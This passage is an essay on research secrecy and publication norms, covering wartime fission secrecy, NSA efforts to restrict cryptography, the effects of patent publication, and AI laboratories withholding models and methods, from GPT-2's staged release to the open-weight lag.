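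He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures may also hint at where competitors should invest. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing. A rival that had shifted its money to later stages of training could take this as a sign that pretraining still brings gains, much as Google seems to have taken GPT-3 as a sign that larger size did. The hint is probably less useful now, because every large developer can track the same measure on its own models.

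A common limit requires scores that are comparable and that someone can check. Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make the comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this a special case. Other companies would report scores on different text. Pachocki himself notes that perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

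Rivals may also have reasons to stay quiet. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi suggests securities law may have made it risky for the company to publish such figures before 14 December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

Revealing how far along competitors are can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can gain speed by taking less care over safety. In their model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to neglect safety. An enforceable limit would remove much of that reason. Pachocki's essay did not set a first limit, specify the safety milestone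 or identify who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Competitors could use his figures as soon as he published them, but the figures' value for coordination depends on an agreement that nobody has written yet.

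## How do wartime and commercial research differ in what secrecy can achieve?

The physicists who agreed in 1940 to screen one another's papers had advantages that commercial researchers usually lack. They feared the same enemy, they soon worked for the same government, and nobody expected them to sell products based on their research. The table compares their situation with that of commercial researchers in peacetime.

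| | American fission research, 1940–45 | Commercial research in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government, almost alone from 1942 | Companies and investors, alongside public grants |
| Who can compel silence | The government, through classification, contracts and secrecy orders | Employers, through contracts; the government only in special cases |
| Independent teams | A few, mostly absorbed into one project | Many, often in rival countries |
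| Common adversary | Germany | Usually none; firms hide results from each other |
| Movement of staff | Mostly between sites of the same project | Between competing employers |
| Reward for publishing | Small during the war, though a dated manuscript protected the author's credit | Reputation, better jobs and easier recruitment |
| How long secrecy must last | Until the bomb was ready or the war was over | As long as the result stays dangerous or profitable |
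| Sale of the product | None | Necessary, so buyers and rivals can study it |

These conditions often occur together, but some can hold without the others. American nuclear secrecy outlasted the war because the government kept paying for the research and controlling the materials. A company can also keep a technical secret for years in peacetime if few people know it and the product doesn't reveal it. Which of these conditions hold therefore matters more than whether a country is at war. In the 1970s, most of the wartime conditions stopped applying to cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, and the American government tried several ways to restrict it.

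### The NSA and the academics

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, had little outside competition in cryptography until banks began to need codes and universities began to study them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method by which two people who have never met can agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

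Such papers could help foreign governments adopt codes that the NSA would struggle to break. Wallerstein (1982) writes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that they might also endanger American codes, which had to last a long time. Some equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030. The NSA wanted silence for decades, much longer than the few years the physicists had needed.

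Hellman had tried not to interfere with the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. A list of those topics would presumably have shown outsiders where to look.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He warned that papers at its coming symposium might break the law on arms exports, which treated military cryptography as a munition. The institute held the symposium as planned. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would support them legally, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

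The government did have power over inventions, because a 1951 law had made the wartime system of secrecy orders permanent. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. The maximum penalties were the same as in 1941. Three engineers in Seattle received another order for a cheap voice scrambler. The Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible, but Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was behind the order. The engineers took their story to the journal *Science*. The government lifted both orders within the year, after widely reported protests.

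The NSA then tried to influence what researchers worked on. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of America's basic research, that publishing the likely results of two proposals would seriously harm national security. He suggested that Adleman and Rivest, who had written the proposals, seek NSA funding instead. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the mathematicians' position with that of the physicists who had lost their freedom from government control at Los Alamos.

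The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. It required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his money in 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

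### A review that authors could ignore

Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

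In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal had to comply, whereas wartime editors had waited for Breit's committee to decide.

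Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. The government never made review compulsory for all cryptography papers, but export rules later caused some of the trouble he had predicted.

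By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found that two had implications for national security. According to Wallerstein, everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. The field then had a few dozen researchers and published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of them seem to have cooperated. But researchers with the most sensitive papers may have been the least willing to submit them. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially as more people entered the field. It also disliked a procedure in which the journal and the agency read a paper at the same time.

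### Why cryptography kept spreading

The review was unlikely to slow the field as a whole, since the NSA did not object to 44 of the 46 papers. Researchers also held an open cryptography conference, CRYPTO 81, in the year of the proposal. Its programme, listed in the dblp bibliography, included Adleman on testing whether a number is prime and Manuel Blum on tossing a coin fairly by telephone. A study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that companies, universities and civilian agencies were making progress despite the restrictions.

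Secrecy was probably harder to maintain in cryptography than in wartime nuclear research mainly because no single sponsor controlled the field. Nuclear physicists who quarrelled with the Manhattan Project had nowhere else to obtain enriched uranium, whereas cryptographers needed little equipment and could apply to the NSF or work for IBM if they quarrelled with the NSA. Academics also built their careers on published papers, and companies wanted codes that their customers could trust. The NSA began offering its own unclassified grants in the 1982 financial year, but by then researchers had other sponsors.

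A single reader who refused to comply could also defeat a request for secrecy. In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. The programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on an internet discussion group.

Independent discovery limited what even full secrecy could achieve. At GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, Clifford Cocks worked out a system essentially the same as RSA in 1973. The British government kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT researchers discovered it independently in 1977, so the secrecy delayed everyone else by about four years.

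A commercial company can also keep an important dual-use result secret for years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use, discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing what it does to pairs of similar messages. They made the cipher resistant to the attack, and at the NSA's request IBM said nothing about the method. Academics could study the finished cipher but could not easily tell why IBM had designed it that way, and nobody published the attack until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it around 1990. IBM kept the secret for about sixteen years because few people knew it and the company had its own reasons to cooperate.

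Other secrets inside products were not kept as well. RSA Data Security sold a cipher called RC4 from 1987 without revealing how it worked. In 1994 someone anonymously posted the code on the internet, and people with licensed copies confirmed that it matched. The government had a similar experience with the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while leaving officials a way to listen, under a scheme that ACM (1994) described as voluntary. The chip's cipher was classified, but Matt Blaze, who later published the weakness in master keys, obtained a test device and showed that users could disable the officials' access.

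The NSA may also have cared more about products than papers. For much of the 1990s, American companies could not freely export mass-market software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a network of ordinary computers could try them all in days. The export rules did little to keep the mathematics from foreign readers, but they delayed the spread of strong encryption in the software most people used. On this reading, the government lost the argument over publication but still got much of what it wanted for another decade. Which reading is right depends on whether the measure is knowledge of strong encryption or its use.

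### Bernstein and the export rules

The export rules could also apply to the papers. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials had applied them to academic research, even at open meetings within the United States, because presenting work to a foreigner in the audience might count as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this in court. In 1992 he had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, a cipher he had written, as a paper and as source code (the form of a program that people write and read). Officials told him Snuffle was a munition. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered his code.

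A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the government could not require Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his. An appeals court upheld her decision in 1999 by two votes to one, then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The Clinton administration relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. In another case that year, *Junger v. Daley*, a different appeals court also treated source code as speech but sent the dispute back to a lower court without striking down the rules.

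Bernstein's court victories never became a settled national rule, though people often cite his case as proof that the American government can't restrict the publication of software. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports the view of export-control lawyers that the government had so far won free-speech challenges to the arms-export rules, sometimes narrowly. Bernstein's victories don't fit that description well. An AI researcher could still cite them in defence of published code, but they may offer less protection for a model's weights, which nobody can read as an explanation.

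### Open or classified

Cryptography was part of a wider argument about what the Soviet Union was learning from American science. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, addressed that argument in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. The panel's main worry about campuses was the know-how that visitors could gain by working on a project for a long time.

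It proposed leaving university research completely open unless the technology met all of four criteria:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

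Research that met all four criteria but did not justify classification fell into a small "gray area". The government could bar citizens of certain countries from taking part in gray-area projects it funded. It could also ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning the country should rely more on staying ahead than on hiding what it knew.

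The panel doubted that other fields could copy the cryptographers' voluntary review. Wallerstein, a consultant to the panel, pointed out that most cryptographers knew each other, that the NSA used cryptography itself and so could judge the papers, and that few papers caused a problem. An agency reviewing AI papers would face many thousands a year, most of them about general methods whose uses nobody can foresee.

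In September 1985, President Reagan adopted a simpler rule that omitted Corson's middle category. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Researchers may publish such work freely unless the government classifies it or a statute restricts it.

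Scientists mostly welcomed it. A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole. The exception for statutes also left export-control law in place, which the export-control lawyers told the National Academies creates an odd incentive. Researchers can free an unclassified result from some of the export rules by publishing it, however sensitive it is, but may bring it under those rules if they agree to hold it back.

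NSDD-189 is still in force, although the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees signs that the government is narrowing it for projects or partners it considers risky. The directive offers little guidance on the most advanced AI, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. Companies may keep such work secret for any reason, but the directive doesn't give them a public-safety reason to do so.

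AI would meet at least the first two of Corson's criteria and arguably the third, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is harder to meet. DeepSeek's R1 paper came from China, so an American ban on publishing the same method would have kept it from American readers and few others. An unpublished technique known to only one American laboratory might meet the fourth criterion until someone else finds the technique.

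### What inventors gained from earlier publication

A change in American patent law makes it possible to measure how much a commercial field gains when results come out sooner. Before 2000, the Patent Office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the idea, warning that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

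Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American patents with applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office had always published after 18 months. Because each comparison involved the same invention, differences in quality between inventions could not explain the result. The economists tested whether the American patents gained relative to their European counterparts among applications filed from 29 November 2000, when the new American rule took effect. Their working paper estimates that the law brought disclosure forward by about two years, while the version published in 2023 estimates a year and a half.

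After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from other inventors over the ten years following disclosure, relative to their twins. The gain was 5.7% over five years, but over three years their citations fell relative to their twins'. The time until other inventors first cited them fell by a quarter or more, partly because the patents were published earlier. Companies' citations of their own patents, which they could read all along, did not rise significantly.

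The evidence on duplicated work is more indirect. Hegde and colleagues used the technical categories assigned to patents to measure how closely each one resembled later patents in its field. Moderately related patents became more alike, by about 12% at the midpoint of the scale, while the most similar patents became about 2% less alike. They infer that inventors were building on what they read and avoiding what others had already done, though some inventors may have done the same research as before and described it differently once they could see a rival's application. Applicants also abandoned up to 5% fewer applications, but this figure comes from a simple comparison of the years before and after the law.

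The estimates may be too low, since anyone could already read the European twin. When the economists used Japanese twins, which fewer American inventors could read, the time to the first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins under the same method. Fears that faster publication would hurt inventors also look exaggerated. Publicly listed firms that had faced longer delays raised their research spending by about 4% for every 16 months the law cut from the delay. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months sooner.

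These results are consistent with Gross's finding that wartime secrecy delayed follow-on invention by firms without government contracts. They don't imply that an AI company would gain by publishing its training methods. A patent applicant can expect a legal monopoly in return for disclosure, but a company that publishes a method without patenting it gives it to competitors and gets no monopoly. Citations also count only the inventors who used a document lawfully, so an attacker who benefited from earlier publication would not appear in the data.

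### Where AI companies fit

AI companies keep secrets mainly to stop rivals from copying them, and what helps a rival is often different from what helps a criminal. A technique that halves the cost of training is worth hiding from Google, but a fraudster who rents a finished model has no use for it. The same company may sell the fraudster access to its model, or give away a model's weights to attract developers. More commercial secrecy could therefore do little to reduce misuse.

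The law only partly protects trade secrets. It punishes people who steal them or break a promise to keep them, but it allows competitors to discover the same thing independently or work it out from the product. Employees also take their know-how with them when they leave, as some OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. Departing employees may not take files, but they still remember which experiments failed. California, where both companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

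Government pressure in 2026 has made the line between wartime and commercial research less clear. The American government issued an export-control directive on AI in June. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported that the NSF plans to forbid the use of its money for research with organisations that other agencies have flagged as security risks, many of them Chinese companies. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced measures to protect research the department funds from foreign influence and theft. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reported that a White House strategy in August called for "novel security solutions". The two funding agencies are concerned more with who takes part in research than with what the papers contain, which fits the Corson panel's view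 that know-how passes between people who work together.

Those who think AI is becoming more like wartime research can point to a common adversary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. The cost of training also keeps the number of leading teams small, which makes them easier for a government to supervise. If the government became the largest customer for the best models, it could require secrecy in its contracts, as it did in the 1940s. Companies that worry about misuse already share an enemy too, since a criminal who learns to get past one model's safeguards may try the same method on the others.

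In commercial AI research, by contrast, private investors and customers pay for most of the work, and companies have to sell access to recover the money. Every sale gives someone a chance to study the model or train another on its answers. China also has capable laboratories, some of which publish. Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These figures may overstate the change, because scores bunch together near the top of a test, and a small gap in scores can represent many months of work. He also uses them to argue against loosening regulation, not against secrecy. Even so, the Chinese teams quickly caught up with models whose makers had withheld a great deal.

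For now, the case against long-term secrecy in AI research is stronger. The American government can press AI companies, but it doesn't fund most of their research or control everyone who could repeat it. Secrecy may still delay the spread of a result by a few months, which can be enough for a software maker to finish a patch. To keep a dangerous method out of circulation for decades, as the NSA hoped to do with codes, the government would probably have to fund the research itself and control computer chips as tightly as it once controlled uranium. It would also need foreign developers to keep the same secret.

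## What have AI laboratories stopped publishing, and has it slowed others?

In 2019 OpenAI published the method behind its GPT-2 language model but held back the largest version for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2023 it began selling access to GPT-4 on the day it announced the model, but kept the method secret. Google tightened its publishing rules the same year. The leading laboratories used to worry mostly about strangers abusing their models, but now they also withhold knowledge that rivals could use. It is hard to tell whether withholding this knowledge has slowed rivals, because they have meanwhile gained money, chips and more published results from others.

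### GPT-2's staged release

Staged release means publishing successively more capable versions of a system while watching for harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. The company published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (weights), in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

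OpenAI used the months in between to study the risks and gave four research groups early access to the larger versions. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist positions, including white supremacy and jihadism, and got it to produce propaganda for those positions.

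OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred was machine-written, about five in six of the flagged articles would have been written by people.

OpenAI staff watched online forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing it, but no code or working tools, and those people seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to press coverage of the first announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created a small attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense. They also admitted that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

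Meanwhile, other groups were rebuilding GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five that had succeeded, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI's plan. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to an essay from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Reading the paper had not been enough to build the copy. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes undocumented problems with Google's specialised chips that he had to solve by trial and error.

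*OpenGPT-2* announced in August a full-size copy of GPT-2, built at Brown University, that anyone could download. The two master's students behind it had never worked on language models before. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. OpenAI had published little about how it cleaned its training text and did not answer the students' questions, so they assembled a similar collection from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They took most of their code and settings from Grover, although Grover's makers had also held back their largest models at first. The copy did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests the students ran.

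The public therefore had a model as large as the full GPT-2 after about six months instead of nine. OpenAI kept to its timetable anyway, because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It conceded that motivated people could replicate such models without its help, and expected staging to mainly affect people with little or moderate skill.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. The company's caution may have prevented misuse, or the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI still saw nothing alarming in the months after the Brown copy appeared, which slightly favours the second explanation.

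A later attempt at staged release went worse. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, hosted on its own computers before it released the weights, but somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Recommendations and conference rules

OpenAI had also wanted to start a debate about publication norms. Many machine learning researchers accused it of seeking attention and of making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, took up the question. In 2021 it made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

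- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work in every paper, and should make it normal to discuss the work's consequences.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early in a project, and should praise researchers who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should take account of these discussions in peer review, and should set up a separate process for judging papers by their risks.

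These recommendations are more about how to think through harm than about what to withhold. The Partnership also listed ways a careful laboratory could lose out. A competitor might launch a similar system while the laboratory was still preparing safeguards, or a talented young researcher might choose an employer that let her publish everything, because that would help her career. The Partnership shared Whittlestone and Ovadya's worry that companies might use responsibility as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

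In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impacts of their research, good and bad. A year later it replaced the statement with checklist questions. Researchers seldom have training in predicting social effects, and they write such statements when the work is finished and they want to publish it. The Partnership on AI asked whether publishing a list of possible harms might give someone ideas for causing them.

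The impact statement requirement did not force anyone to withhold a result, so it probably had little direct effect on how results spread. There is better evidence about another kind of conference rule. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked each experimental paper for seven things that help others repeat the work, such as code, data and a description of the hardware.

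The share of papers offering both code and data rose from 11% to 64%. During those years, four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists and the fifth introduced an optional statement, so Coakley and colleagues compared the trends before and after. Only 15 of the 35 trends (seven items at each of five conferences) rose faster afterwards, which is no better than chance. Descriptions of hardware were the one clear exception. Researchers had apparently begun to expect code and data from each other before the conferences asked for them.

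### From withholding models to withholding methods

Conference papers became more open while the leading laboratories became more secretive. Both trends are possible because Coakley and colleagues could count only the papers people chose to submit. The share of papers with at least one industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. From 2018, the remaining industry papers tended to document their experiments slightly better than academic papers did. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now mainly publish work that resembles academic research or work whose code no longer gives them an advantage.

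In 2015, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the industry's secrecy about both weights and training procedures from GPT-3, in 2020. That date is right for weights but too early for much of the training procedure, since OpenAI's GPT-3 paper described the model's design and hyperparameters (training settings). Cottier, who reviewed nine similar models for Rethink Priorities in 2022, found that their developers had nearly always published the same kind of detail. However, five of the nine had no public training code, and no developer had given outsiders the weights before May 2022.

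He put this openness down partly to recruitment. Good researchers want credit for their work, and they can judge a laboratory's results more easily when the details are public. A company might also gain directly from publishing one component and not another. Nvidia released the code for its Megatron language model but kept the weights private. Releasing the code encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips.

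OpenAI made a larger break with open publication in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave test results and a long account of the model's risks, but left out the model's size and design, and the hardware, amount of computing, data and method used to train it. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later.

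A month earlier, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to a Washington Post report that May. From then on, researchers were to share their work only after Google had turned it into a product. GPT models are built on the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some said it had become harder to publish results that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad. One doubted that the company would release the transformer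 paper today.

GPT-4's size is useful to a rival but not to a fraudster, so keeping it secret points to a commercial motive. Weights are useful to both, so withholding them could serve either purpose. A six-month delay in publication also fits a commercial motive better than a protective one, because a head start is most valuable in that period, while a dangerous method will usually be just as dangerous six months later unless somebody has used the delay to prepare a defence.

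Some of the people involved were still worried about misuse. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason the company had not released its language models, and that her managers were genuinely worried. She was speaking about the years before ChatGPT, when Google had less to lose commercially by waiting.

In more recent interviews, researchers cited commercial reasons for secrecy more often than security. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, who were asked whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected them to be released. Competitive advantage came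 up as a reason for secrecy in 12 interviews, saving scarce computing power for the company's own research in 10, and security or preventing the spread of the capability in six. These are predictions, and only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted an interview, but several of them worked at the companies in question.

### What would open publication have saved a follower?

Before laboratories stopped publishing their methods, Cottier tried to estimate how much those methods saved a follower. His figures are judgements with 90% confidence intervals. He estimated that published hyperparameters save 8% of the computing needed for a GPT-3-like model (1% to 20%). His own guess was that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of that computing, but an experienced researcher had told him it was about 10%. He gave the researcher's view three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, then halved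 that because a follower could have borrowed settings from similar published models. For a copy of GPT-3, the saving came to roughly $440,000, with a range of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

EleutherAI's volunteers copied GPT-3's settings because they could not afford to search for their own. Cottier guessed that this saved them two weeks (zero to six). He estimated that missing training code delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six) and Meta by two weeks (one to six), on a project whose logbook covered about eleven weeks. These estimates are just as uncertain.

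The largest developers already had private code, and Cottier was 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up their next model by no more than a month. Immediately publishing a new and much more efficient technique could have helped them far more, but he had no clear case of this to measure.

His forecasts about publication have mostly held up. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would become more closed on average in each following year, and 65% confident that Google would openly publish fewer of its best models. GPT-4 and the new rules at Google fit both predictions. The first is hard to score year by year, though, because Google and OpenAI have since released open-weight models (Gemma and gpt-oss, respectively) while keeping their most capable models closed.

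He also expected groups without access to react by demanding it, and at least one capable developer, possibly Meta, to keep giving models away for at least five years. Meta did release its Llama models, but many others came from Mistral in France and then from Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. He thought this source of diffusion would probably shrink after those five years, which end in late 2027, either because the leading developers had moved too far ahead or because even generous developers had decided that the models were too dangerous to release.

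### How much does secret technique matter?

Cottier's estimates concern the recipes of 2020. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked what a company's private techniques are worth in more recent models. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated the computing used for training from each model's size and the amount of text it had learned from. Then they fitted this equation:

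ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder

Here y is the share of questions the model answered correctly, corrected for guessing, and C is the amount of computing used to train it. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which rises by 0.79 when computing grows tenfold. That would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term measures shared progress, meaning how much better everybody's models became for the same computing. The company term shows whether one developer's models consistently do better than expected from their computing and date. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

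Computing power explains 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models. Each company's own techniques explain 14% to 34%, depending on which models the economists include, although their introduction gives 14% to 18%. Shared progress explains 3% to 10%, and differences between individual models explain much of the rest.

The table splits two changes into their parts, measured in log-odds, and the breakdown differs between them. The first change is the rise in the best score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the second, developers found ways to reach a modest score with a much smaller model.

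| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest major-developer model above 15%: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training computing | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best models improved mainly because companies used about 5,000 times as much computing to train them. The computing that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell about fiftyfold, and private techniques contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to computing. They also think technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because some efficiency gains stay private.

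This would mean that a secret recipe protects a leading laboratory less than its data centres do. A competitor with the recipe but not the chips could not have built GPT-4.5. Secrecy matters more for small, cheap models, which a criminal or a poorly funded group could afford to train.

The evidence is weakest for the companies that publish least. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't disclose how much computing went into their main models, so the economists used an outside website's estimates. The regression implies that OpenAI used computing about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no advantage at all, as are those for Anthropic and xAI. The main results held when the economists removed the models with estimated computing, but that also removed much of the evidence on the most secretive laboratories.

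Some of the "secret sauce" may be high-quality data and teacher models rather than secret technique, since Mertens and colleagues count all of these as part of it. A small model trained on a larger teacher model's answers looks very efficient because the figure for its computing leaves out the computing used for the teacher.

The data also stop before most of the recent advances. The economists excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they did not know how much computing such models use while answering. When they included these models, computing still had the largest influence on the best scores, but its influence was smaller. Since 2024, private knowledge may have mattered most in training models to reason, and this study can't measure its effect there.

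### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models have probably narrowed the gap with closed ones while the leading laboratories were publishing less, which suggests that secrecy has not protected the leaders well. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures the lag between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In November 2024 it found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of about four months, though it used a different method.

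In two earlier cases, too, more openness evidently did not shorten the lag. OpenAI published how it built GPT-3, and Meta still took two years to release a comparable model. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a similar level 16 months later. By 2024, however, Meta had far more chips and experience, and many other companies had joined the field.

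The measured lag of four months does not show whether secrecy slows followers, because we don't know how long they would take if the same laboratories published everything. If they would then catch up in one month, secrecy gives the leaders three more months, which is a long time in a field that moves this fast. If they would still need four months to raise money and train the model, secrecy gives the leaders nothing. Hegde and colleagues could compare American patents with European patents on the same inventions, but there is no model equivalent to GPT-4 whose makers published the method.

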